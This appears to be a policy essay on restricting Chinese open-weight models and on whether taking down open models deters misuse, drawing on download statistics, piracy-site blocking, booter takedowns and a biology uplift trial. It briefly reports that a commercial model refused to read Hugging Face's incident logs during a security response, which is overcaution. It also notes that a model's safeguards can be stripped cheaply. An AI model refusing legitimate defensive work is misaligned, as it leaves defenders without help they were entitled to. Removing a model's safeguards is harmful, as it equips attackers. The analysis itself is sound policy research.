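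Using foreign hosts could make one of the original problems worse, because a startup that now sends its customers' data to a provider in California might send it to one in China, or to a company it knows nothing about. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, made this argument in comments quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, writing that frightening the biggest cloud companies out of serving Chinese models "will just drive startups to sketchier providers". He thought regulatory risk could deter banks and other regulated companies without frightening off the cloud companies. OpenAI competes with these models and would benefit from such a policy, but Ball's point about startups is an argument for restraint.

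A company can also run the model itself on offline machines, where regulators would be unlikely to notice it. For K3, this takes at least 20 expensive cards and people who know how to run them. Renting the machines is cheaper at first, but cloud providers may have to check their customers' identities. Pressure on hosts would therefore hurt a startup more than a company the size of Airbnb. Large companies are more sensitive to the other measures because they have regulators, government contracts and a public reputation to think about.

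Renamed derivatives are harder to deal with. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, but users see an American product. A rule against hosting Kimi would need to specify whether it covered Composer 2, and whether it covered models with only a little of Kimi left in them. DoorDash told the committees that it checks the digital fingerprints of model files. This can confirm that nobody has tampered with a known file, but it can't show that an unfamiliar file descends from Kimi. A bill of materials could help, but a company with something to hide could leave out the base model.

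Someone who lost access to hosted K3 could still run a useful Chinese model at home, but it would be noticeably weaker. K3 compressed to 2 bits per parameter would probably lose some quality and would still take up 700 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold a 4-bit model with at most 48 billion parameters, about one fifty-eighth of K3's total, and the need for working memory lowers that limit. Developers can train a small model on K3's outputs, and it may match K3 on a narrow task such as sorting customer complaints, but it won't match K3 on long and complicated work.

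### The objections

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, sees the push for restrictions as an attempt by OpenAI and Anthropic to get rid of cheaper rivals. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies came to the administration with an idea for banning open-source models. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to look closely at their security concerns, but it doesn't show that those concerns are false.

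Users have a more practical objection, which is that Chinese models cost less. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Coinbase's chief executive said that using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its use of AI grew. K3 is more expensive at $15, but that is still less than a third of Fable 5's price. The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model is competitive at the price and performance customers want. Some companies also want to modify a model or run it privately, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its own systems, and they can't do that with a closed American model.

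Two Chinese analysts make similar points more bluntly in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. They argue that American companies benefit from Chinese models and that restrictions would be hard or impossible to enforce. The second claim is too strong. Nobody could enforce a ban on every private copy of K3, but a few large American hosts could make the model much harder to use.

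Whether that would make anyone safer depends on the danger. One concern is that a Chinese model might harm its own users, for example by inserting vulnerable code into their software. Pressure on American hosts would reduce this risk for the companies that stopped using the model. Uren finds the committees' evidence for this risk "a bit handwavy", since they warn mainly of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which is a reason to be careful with any model.

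The other concern is that attackers might use a powerful model against someone else. Here the committees have better evidence. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But an attacker with that much money doesn't need a reputable American host, and can rent machines abroad and load the weights under any name. If American providers dropped the model, the customers who lost it would be overwhelmingly ordinary businesses, and the providers could no longer watch for attacks in requests to it.

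K3, the model that started this argument, alarmed Washington mainly because it was good, cheap and Chinese. However, a joint evaluation published by American and British government institutes on 23 July found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

A competitive American open-weight model would weaken several of these objections, and the committees recommend a national effort to produce one. Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam are already available. If one of them came close to K3 at a similar price, providers could drop K3 without losing many customers, and officials could probably persuade them much more easily.

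## Counting downloads and derivatives after a withdrawal

An inference provider that drops a model knows which customers have lost access, but a developer that withdraws open weights has no comparable list of users. The best public evidence is usually Hugging Face's download counter, which gives a rough idea of a model's popularity. Estimating the effect of a withdrawal requires finding the surviving copies, adding up their download counts and comparing the total with downloads before the withdrawal. No reliable pre-withdrawal figure is available for VibeVoice or Mage-Flow.

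### What counts as a download

A model's page on Hugging Face shows "Downloads last month", which covers the previous 30 days. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, in a version from October 2024, explains that the hub counts requests for certain files, called query files, usually the model's small configuration file, config.json. Large models are often split into ten or more weight files, so counting requests for a single small file avoids counting one download many times.

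Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some formats. GGUF is a format for running compressed models on home computers, and each GGUF file normally contains a whole model. Hugging Face therefore counts every file, so a user who downloads a repository with seven compressed versions can add seven downloads. For image models that use the diffusers library, Hugging Face counts requests for the library's index file and for weight files at the top level of the repository, which people often download by hand.

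The hub counts both GET and HEAD requests as downloads. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request only asks for information about it, such as its size. A program that has already cached the model can send a HEAD request to check for a newer version, and the hub then records a download even though no weights were transferred.

The 30-day figure leaves out everyone who got the model earlier. Hugging Face also publishes an all-time total, but that has been unreliable too. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a user showed that the all-time count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4% between 8 and 13 June 2026. The count for one Qwen model dropped by 1.7 million. An all-time total should never fall. A Hugging Face employee replied that the drops were a known issue.

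### Errors in the count

Automated programs account for many downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test changes to their code, although hardly anyone uses that model. People can also inflate a count on purpose. According to The Hacker News, the attackers behind the fake OpenAI repository probably inflated its count, which reached 244,000 downloads in 18 hours.

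Other errors make the count too low. A page can show zero downloads if it has no recognised query file, or if users' software fetches the weights without requesting that file, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. The counter also misses torrents, private copies and downloads from other hubs. For example, LeeAeron's *VibeVoice 7B*, a mirror of VibeVoice's larger version, came from a ModelScope page under Microsoft's name, and Hugging Face does not count downloads there.

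A withdrawal can change these errors as well as the number of users. While the official page is up, programs with a cached copy may keep checking it and adding to its download count. Once the developer deletes the page, those checks fail and no longer appear in any public count, so the recorded total could fall sharply even though the same people are still using the model. In the first days after a withdrawal, downloads from mirrors can rise without adding users, as people who already have the model download a backup.

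The official page's count also disappears with the page, unless somebody saved it. Organisations that pay for a Team or Enterprise plan can see downloads for each of their own models, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so Microsoft may know how often its withdrawn models were downloaded. But it wouldn't see these statistics for other people's mirrors, and only Hugging Face could see both.

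### How the hub records a model's parent

Uploaders can use the metadata on a model's page to name the parent model it was derived from. Hugging Face uses this label to draw a "model tree", which links the model to its parent and counts the parent's other derivatives. If the uploader omits the label, Hugging Face may have no record that the two models are related.

The derivatives of VibeVoice's larger version no longer form a single tree. cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, a set of compressed versions, still lists Microsoft's deleted page as its parent. *vibevoice hindi 7b*, a version fine-tuned to speak Hindi, and marksverdhei's *VibeVoice-7B INT8 Quantized* (2025) instead list a mirror by an account called vibevoice. The mirror's tree listed three compressed versions on 11 January 2026 and five by 28 August, including *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*. A researcher who counted only the mirror's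 descendants would miss cstr's versions, and could not start from Microsoft's page because it no longer exists.

Some copies have no parent label. AEmotionStudio put the larger version in a repository with three other VibeVoice models so that an app could download any of them from one place. The repository's metadata lists no parent, and a single download count for the repository couldn't show which of the four models people had downloaded.

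Searching for links to the original paper is another way to find derivatives. On 24 August 2026, Hugging Face's page for the *VibeVoice Technical Report* listed 85 models that cited it. The list is useful for finding candidates, but it includes Microsoft's own Realtime model, which was never withdrawn, so 85 is not a count of the larger version's derivatives.

### Five years of download logs

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under peer review, analyses Hugging Face's own logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, a much better record than the public counter. The logs count at most one download per user, model and day, which removes most repeated requests from the same source. The paper excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, leaving 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads. The paper describes the dataset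 as public.

The researchers studied which developers and countries dominate open models, but their logs could also show what happens after a model is withdrawn. Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks like the best case for this. The image model came out in 2022, and Runway, which had published it on Hugging Face, removed its page in August 2024. The paper ranks models whose pages were created between August 2024 and August 2025. A page called stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second to DeepSeek-R1, with 2.4% of downloads, and another called stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive had 1.1%. Since the model was already about two years old, these pages must be re-uploads.

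Many of these downloads probably came from software that loads the model automatically, after its maintainers had replaced Runway's address with a new one. Still, many people clearly found the replacements. A researcher could compare weekly downloads from Runway's page before August 2024 with those from the re-uploads over the following year to see what share of downloads one very popular model kept after its withdrawal. Runway's figures may be missing from the dataset, because the paper describes its sample as models available on the hub, but Hugging Face may still have them.

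The comparison would also need the raw logs, because the paper's main figures leave out downloads of models more than a year old. The paper does this to exclude old models that software keeps loading automatically, but a re-uploaded copy of an old model counts as new. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore seem to return to use when someone re-uploaded it.

Another problem is that downloads of a withdrawn model's mirrors and conversions may be credited to several names. The paper credits derivatives to their original developer by following the parent labels back to the oldest known model, but if a parent page is unavailable, it credits the download to the copy's own uploader.

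The logs cover only one of Microsoft's three withdrawals, that of WizardLM 2 in April 2024. 404 Media reported that the model was online for just a few hours, so there is no normal month to use as a baseline, but the logs could show whether people kept downloading the re-uploads or soon lost interest. The logs can include at most the first few days of VibeVoice, which was released on 25 August 2025 and withdrawn the following month.

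### How to measure the effect of a withdrawal

The retained share measures how much downloading continues after a withdrawal:

retained share = downloads of all copies after withdrawal ÷ downloads of all copies before

The two periods should be equally long. "All copies" means the official page, its mirrors and any conversions that do the same job. Counting only the official page would always give zero, because the page is gone.

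A researcher would start by looking for files whose digital fingerprints match those of the original weight files. Converted versions won't match, so they would have to be found by parent label, name, documentation and file size. Whether to include fine-tuned versions depends on the purpose of the count. If the concern is voice cloning, a Hindi version that can still clone voices should be included.

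The researcher would then add up the monthly downloads before and after the withdrawal, leaving out the days around it, when people rush to save copies. The researcher would also have to treat a dash as a missing count, since the real number could be in the thousands.

Downloads also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to a withdrawal. Many people try a new model when it comes out and then lose interest, so a model withdrawn in its second week might have lost half its downloads anyway. To allow for this, the researcher needs controls, which are similar models of about the same age that stayed online:

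adjusted retained share = retained share ÷ (controls' downloads after ÷ controls' downloads before)

Suppose a model and its copies had 10,000 downloads in the month before its withdrawal, and the surviving copies had 6,000 in the month after. The retained share is 60%. If downloads of the controls fell to 80% of their earlier level over the same period, the adjusted share is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%. The withdrawal would then explain a loss of about a quarter, and the rest would be ordinary loss of interest. (These numbers are invented.)

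Another model by the same developer may be a poor control, because people who can't find the withdrawn model may download that one instead. Its count would then rise, making the loss look bigger than it was. It would be better to use several models from different developers, and to choose them before looking at the results.

The retained share is based on downloads, so it does not measure residual access, which is the number of people who still have access to the model. Someone who kept a copy still has access without downloading anything. The retained share can even exceed 100% if news of the withdrawal attracts people who had never heard of the model.

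Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues give a before-and-after count of this kind.

### The larger version of VibeVoice

Microsoft had the larger version online for at most eleven days, so no full month of downloads exists as a baseline. Nobody seems to have published the official page's download count for those days. The figures from after the withdrawal are better, though they come from different dates.

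The accounts aoi-ot and vibevoice hosted the main mirrors. According to AEmotionStudio, aoi-ot uploaded one on 4 September 2025. The other appears in *VibeVoice Models*, a list of vibevoice's uploads. Hugging Face users can also make public lists of models they like, which display each model's current download count, so saved copies of these lists preserve old counts. KnightAtlasIX's *Audio* has a later figure for the vibevoice mirror, and *august 29 releases* has one for Microsoft's smaller version. One conversion, Sarracino's (2025) *VibeVoice-Large-Q8*, has many of its weights compressed to 8 bits.

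| Copy of the larger version | Type | Downloads in previous 30 days | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| aoi-ot, main copy | Mirror | 18,200, in about a week | About 11 September 2025 |
| aoi-ot, second copy | Mirror | 1,410, in about a week | About 11 September 2025 |
| Sarracino | Conversion | 2,712 | 6 December 2025 |
| marksverdhei | Conversion | 46 | 11 January 2026 |
| vibevoice | Mirror | 21,700 | March 2026 |
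| LeeAeron | Mirror | 64 | 17 May 2026 |
| cstr | Conversion | 1,890 | 21 May 2026 |
| Re-upload of Sarracino's version | Conversion | 1 | 22 May 2026 |
| vibevoice, as listed by KnightAtlasIX | Mirror | 7,410 | 30 May 2026 |
| marksverdhei | Conversion | 136 | 7 June 2026 |
| Vladiussion | Mirror | 3 | 8 August 2026 |

The five figures from 17 May to 7 June add up to about 9,500 downloads a month, more than eight months after the withdrawal, and 78% of them came from the vibevoice mirror. Counting only Vladiussion's mirror, which had three downloads, could make the withdrawal look almost perfectly effective. The total is incomplete because it has no figures from that period for aoi-ot's mirrors, Sarracino's own page or AEmotionStudio's bundle.

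In the September figures, the two aoi-ot mirrors had about 19,600 downloads in their first week, or 2,800 a day. That would be less than half the rate before the withdrawal only if the earlier rate exceeded 5,600 a day. Microsoft's smaller version averaged roughly 4,500 a day in the 30 days before 19 March 2026, but a new Microsoft model could reach 5,600 during its launch. The September figures also come from an unofficial copy of aoi-ot's page, and some of the downloads may have been by people making backups. A large part of the downloading probably continued, but the data are too limited to calculate a percentage.

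Downloads from the vibevoice mirror fell by about two thirds between March and the end of May 2026. The withdrawal happened months earlier and is unlikely to be the cause. Microsoft's smaller version, which it never withdrew, fell from 136,000 monthly downloads on 19 March to 35,100 on 28 July, according to Microsoft's list of VibeVoice models. The list showed 649,000 for the Realtime version on 28 July, so a researcher's results could depend heavily on which VibeVoice model they used as a control.

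The larger version may soon become easier to use. Bezzam adapted it for the Transformers library in *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which includes a short example of voice cloning. The page showed no download count on 27 August 2026. If software starts loading the adapted version automatically, its download count could rise quickly without a similar increase in users.

### Mage-Flow

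Even less data is available for Mage-Flow. Its official pages were up for only about a week, and there seems to be no public record of their download counts.

Download counts for the mirrors don't make up for the missing figures. Hugging Face was not tracking downloads of M-vdBerg's copy on 9 August 2026, according to its page. OsGo's copy had seven monthly downloads, but that number doesn't measure use of the model as a whole, and neither does the count for Vladiussion's mirror of VibeVoice. The most important count is probably the one for Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, because a widely used image program relied on it, but no download figure is available. Comfy-Org had uploaded 58.8 gigabytes of repackaged files by about 25 July, before the withdrawal.

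Hugging Face could probably calculate the retained share for Mage-Flow from its server logs. An outsider would have had to start recording the counts within days of the release, before any sign of a withdrawal. The simplest solution would be for Hugging Face to keep a model's weekly download history when its page disappears. This wouldn't require keeping the weights, and it would let researchers study later withdrawals.

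### From downloads to misuse

The number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist who reinstalls it on several computers can add a download each time. Someone may also try a model and delete it the same day.

People who use the model also do not necessarily misuse it. cstr's versions of VibeVoice can transcribe speech as well as generate it, and the smallest is suitable only for transcription. Some of the 1,890 downloads may therefore have come from people who never generated or cloned a voice.

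The same fall in downloads could accompany very different changes in misuse. Suppose 10,000 people a month download a voice model, 100 of them plan to commit fraud, and a withdrawal cuts downloads by 40%. If fraudsters give up as often as everyone else, 40 of them stop. If they are more determined than the average user, perhaps none do, and the 4,000 people who lose access are all harmless. If most of the fraudsters are acting on a whim, the withdrawal might stop 80 of them.

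To tell these cases apart, researchers would need evidence of misuse itself. VibeVoice might offer some. Its documentation, reproduced in Vladiussion's mirror, describes an inaudible watermark that lets others check whether VibeVoice generated a recording. If the watermark still works in the copies, investigators could look for it in recordings from reported frauds and see whether it became less common after September 2025. They would miss recordings from anyone who had removed the watermark. Finding enough recordings from before the withdrawal for comparison would also be difficult, because the model had been out for less than two weeks.

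## Whether deterring low-skill users justifies a takedown

Defenders of takedowns usually concede that determined users will find another copy, but they expect many other people to give up. Those people may well be the majority of would-be misusers. Stopping them prevents much harm only if they would have done much harm and can't easily switch to another model. Download counts can't show whether the people who give up are the ones who would have done harm.

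### From users to harm

People abandon plans over small obstacles. Someone who feels like making a fake nude picture of a classmate might go ahead if the model is one click away, but give up after finding a dead link and a page of instructions about mirrors. An imperfect barrier can still stop people like this, as Bengio and colleagues argue.

Suppose that 10,000 people would misuse a model, of whom 9,000 are casual and 1,000 are determined. A takedown deters half of the casual users and 2% of the determined ones:

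people deterred = 9,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 4,520

Suppose a takedown reduces the number of misusers by about 45%, but each determined user does 50 times as much harm as a casual one. If a casual user does one unit of harm, 9,000 casual users and 1,000 determined users would do 9,000 + 50,000 = 59,000 units of harm without the takedown.

harm prevented = 4,500 × 1 + 20 × 50 = 5,500 units

So harm falls by only about 9%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI model, and the result depends heavily on the figure of 50. The table shows the result for other values of that figure, with everything else kept the same.

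| Harm by a determined user, compared with a casual one | Fall in users | Fall in harm | A misuse that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45% | 45% | A fake sexual picture of an acquaintance, made on impulse |
| 5 times | 45% | 33% | Harassment with a cloned voice |
| 50 times | 45% | 9% | Fraud by people who do it for a living |
| 1,000 times | 45% | 2% | Ransomware attacks on hospitals and companies |

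The last column is guesswork. A fake nude picture can hurt its victim badly no matter who made it, so deterring casual users could spare many people. But some users make hundreds of these pictures, which would move this misuse down the table. A casual user is unlikely to carry out a serious ransomware attack even with a good model, because the attacker also has to break into a network, negotiate and collect the money.

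In the 50-fold case, deterring one more percent of the determined users prevents 500 units of harm, while deterring one more percent of the casual users prevents 90. A measure that deters a few determined users can therefore prevent more harm than one that deters many casual users.

The example also treats the two groups as separate, although determined users often supply casual ones. A determined user could put the model behind a website and charge a few dollars for access. Casual users could then misuse the model without finding a mirror or installing anything, and many of the 4,500 might come back.

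### When Britain blocked piracy sites

Researchers have measured barriers of this kind in other fields. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court orders that made Britain's main internet providers block piracy sites. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, the most popular site, in 2012, then 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, so users could still get them through another site or a VPN.

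To study the 2014 blocks, the researchers used data on 24,620 people who let a company's software record their browsing. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so. If the blocks changed behaviour, frequent users' behaviour should have changed the most.

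Visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 88%. Affected users also visited other piracy sites less and used paid streaming services 7% to 12% more. Blocking 19 sites also increased paid streaming, although visits to unblocked torrent sites did not fall. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone had no lasting effect on paid streaming, and its users went to other torrent sites and VPN services.

Danaher and colleagues think the difference comes from the effort of switching. Most pirates know a few sites, so if one disappears they use another. If most of their sites disappear at once, they have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk malware, so paying for Netflix may seem easier.

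The size of the effect on piracy is less certain. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith reports an estimate that the 2014 blocks cut total piracy by 22% among affected users. The 2020 paper makes no claim about the size of the effect on unblocked sites, because frequent users' visits to those sites were already declining. It also covered only three months after each round of blocks, so it couldn't show how long the effects lasted, as Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclose that their research programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, but say that they worked without its oversight.

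The results also give some reason to doubt that determined users are almost impossible to deter. Among the 122 people in the 2014 data who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month, average visits to other piracy sites fell from 179 to 62 a month. Some of this drop would probably have happened anyway, since people selected for unusually heavy use tend to return toward normal. The finding also may not apply to AI misuse, because these users could get films legally, whereas someone who wants to defraud pensioners has no legal service to switch to.

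A model takedown will probably achieve less than action against a piracy site, for two further reasons. Film pirates need a site for every new film, so a block keeps affecting existing users, but someone who has already downloaded a model never needs the hub again. Models are also easier to replace. Danaher and colleagues cite research that found a 6.5% to 8.5% rise in film studios' digital revenue after the closure of Megaupload, which stored over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files. Replacing that collection would have been a huge job, whereas one person can re-upload a 17-gigabyte image model in an evening.

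### Police action against attack services

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and using one takes almost no technical skill. Booter customers are therefore a better comparison for casual misusers of AI than film pirates are.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after police action. They counted attacks using decoy machines that attackers mistook for exploitable computers, and checked the results against the totals that booters advertised. They used the season and the long-term trend to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods with far fewer. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) later studied a larger police campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

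| Action | Estimated fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | At least 10 weeks |
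| Seizure of 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Seizure of 13 more, May 2023 | Minimal | None clear |

These effects are large for a barrier that is so easy to get around, but they wear off. If attacks were spread evenly over the year, a 32% fall for ten weeks would prevent about 6% of a year's attacks. The fall after the 2018 operation may have lasted less than ten weeks. *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a later post by the same team on Light Blue Touchpaper, puts it at about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), an independent study of internet traffic, also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly reappeared at a new address.

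Recovery was easy because the operators still had their software and customers. Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 that police seized the following May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the sites that returned after the first round kept nearly the same name.

Traffic to the booter sites that returned was 80% to 90% lower than before. Three quarters of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter tried only one, which suggests that most users didn't know several. Vu and colleagues found no visits through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and only about 2% of visits came through public proxies. Most of these users did not behave like professional criminals, and small obstacles seem to have stopped many of them.

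Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Some customers probably moved to the booters that police had left running, which made up about half the market. A small group of heavy users may also have ordered most of the attacks all along and taken the trouble to find the new addresses. The data don't show which explanation matters more, but in the second case, a takedown could drive away most of a service's visitors and barely reduce the harm.

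Payment obstacles had a similar effect. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, which found that after the service lost access to PayPal, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Even so, the service probably remained profitable.

The longest-lasting effect in the table came from closing a forum's booter section, where sellers advertised and customers found them. This supports the idea that removing an index, such as the archive of models banned from Civitai, can matter more than removing what it lists. But piracy research found that when a German site that only linked to pirated films shut down, new linking sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

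Warning adverts were a much cheaper measure that worked without removing anything. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. Vu and colleagues report that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and that the effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended. A hub could show a similar warning to people who search for a removed model, though it would carry less weight than one from the police.

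Some of the effect of police action also came from fear of arrest, which a takedown by a hub doesn't create. Police action can also backfire. After Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are hard to place in the earlier table, because one successful attack could outweigh all other misuse of a model. Casual users would matter a great deal if a model could turn some of them into capable attackers. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

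The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in summer 2025. The participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

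Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but that difference could have been due to chance. It also got further into most tasks, and more of its members completed the step at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of the combined tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

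For novices like these, the difference between the groups is a rough upper limit on what a takedown could have achieved at the time. The internet group had no AI at all, whereas people who lose one open-weight model can still use others. If all the leading models together added so little, removing one would probably have made even less difference.

But the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Models have improved since then, and people may have got better at using them. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps experienced biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025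 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

The novices in the trial also differ from the people a takedown deters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats technical sophistication and prior knowledge of a field as separate attributes of an attacker. A takedown mainly stops people who are bad with computers or impatient. A programmer who knows no biology can find a mirror in minutes, then fail in the laboratory. A trained virologist who has never run a model at home might give up when the download link is dead, although she could have done far more with the model's answers than the programmer. So "low-skill" may describe different people in arguments about takedowns and in arguments about biological weapons.

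### When another model will do

Even a takedown that everyone obeys achieves little if a comparable model is still online. Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in a test of practical biological knowledge before its release in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. If every hub had removed gpt-oss-120b the day after its release, someone who wanted help with this kind of question could have downloaded one of the other open-weight models.

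One test can't show that models are interchangeable, and OpenAI's researchers still thought the release could add new biological capabilities. But an estimate of a takedown's benefit should count only the harm that people couldn't have done with whatever remained available. Researchers call this additional harm the model's marginal risk.

A takedown may prevent harm only until another developer releases a comparable open-weight model. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If a developer published the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, other open-weight developers might match it in about that time. If a takedown prevents 9% of the harm, as in the 50-fold example, but a comparable model arrives after four months, the takedown prevents about 3% of the harm over a whole year.

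A four-month delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Software companies could fix the vulnerabilities that the model is good at finding, and banks could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. The delay is worth much less when potential victims have no way to prepare, as with fake sexual images.

Hosts could use the same argument to avoid removing anything, since each can point to a similar model on another site. The piracy results partly counter this, because blocking one dominant site mostly moved people elsewhere, but blocking dozens together changed their behavior. Substitution is therefore a reason for hosts to act together on a whole group of similar models, although this is much harder to arrange and affects many more legitimate users.

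Specialised models may have no ready substitute. No general image model will reliably produce a likeness of a woman who isn't famous, so taking down an adapter trained on her photographs makes it harder to generate images of her. But this protection is weakening because newer editing tools need only one picture of her.

### What a takedown costs

A takedown also cuts off researchers. Scientists need the exact weights to check published results, and safety researchers need harmful models to study. A hub can limit this loss by keeping the files and giving them to approved researchers, but someone has to judge the applications. Reviewers may turn away a real student who lacks the backing of a well-known university and approve someone who lies convincingly.

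A takedown can also publicize the model. People who hear that a hub has removed a dangerous model learn that it exists and may infer that it works. In the 50-fold example, the takedown's whole benefit would disappear if the publicity attracted about 112 new determined users, 11% more than the original 1,000, because 98% of the new users would get the model and do 50 units of harm each. But publicity may have discouraged some booter customers in December 2018, though that news included arrests. A hub could remove obscure models without an announcement, but it should probably explain the removal of a popular one, because people will notice anyway and outsiders need to be able to question the decision.

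Deleting an account can also create a security risk, because software often loads a model from an address made up of the account name and the model name. If the hub lets a stranger register the deleted name, the stranger can put a malicious file at the old address, and programs may download it automatically. The hub can prevent this by never reissuing names, and the owner can prevent it by removing only the model and keeping the account, as Microsoft did.

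Reserving names doesn't protect people who search for a mirror, because they have to trust an uploader they don't know. The hub could publish cryptographic hashes of the original files so that people can check a copy. This would protect innocent users from malware, but it would help people who want the model for fraud just as much.

A takedown may do the most harm to people defending themselves, as Hugging Face was when it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack on its systems. Z.AI had released that model a month earlier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in an interview that a defender can't risk refusals or a flagged account during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument, but a commercial model did refuse to read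 his staff's evidence.

In *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, argues that the commercial provider refused because it couldn't check who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that its security team was analysing them, the provider might have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own approach, and Hugging Face couldn't have waited for somebody to build it. But a simpler version, in which companies register their security teams before an emergency, seems feasible.

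A takedown also wouldn't affect defenders who already have a copy of the model. It would mainly hurt those who hadn't prepared, such as a small company's only technician, who looks for the model during an attack and finds a dead link. The same dead link might stop a casual misuser, but the technician has less time to look for another copy. If a comparable model is available, both can switch to it, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of the takedown.

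### When a takedown is worth its cost

Legitimate users usually far outnumber misusers, so small losses to each legitimate user add up. Suppose the takedown in the 50-fold example also takes the model away from 100,000 harmless users. It prevents 5,500 units of harm, so it is justified only if the average harmless user's loss is less than about one eighteenth of the harm a casual misuser would have done. The takedown is easily justified if the misuse is a fake nude picture of a real person and the loss is an hour spent switching to another image model, but not if the misuse is offensive text and the loss is a research project.

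An adapter made to generate sexual images of one particular woman has almost no legitimate use, so a hub should remove it even if removal stops only a few people. The hub should also remove identical copies and close the accounts that keep uploading them.

A capable voice-cloning model is a harder case because many people use such models for audiobooks or to replace a voice they have lost. A takedown makes sense if fraud is common, similar models are scarce and the large hubs also remove converted versions. VibeVoice met few of these conditions, and the surviving copies of its larger version were still downloaded thousands of times a month.

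Hosts could rely mostly on access gates for general language models that no longer refuse requests. They could reserve takedowns for models marketed for crime and for the rare model that is much better at something dangerous than any other open-weight model. They would have to take down a model of the second kind within hours, before many people had copied it, and warn anyone who could use the delay to prepare.

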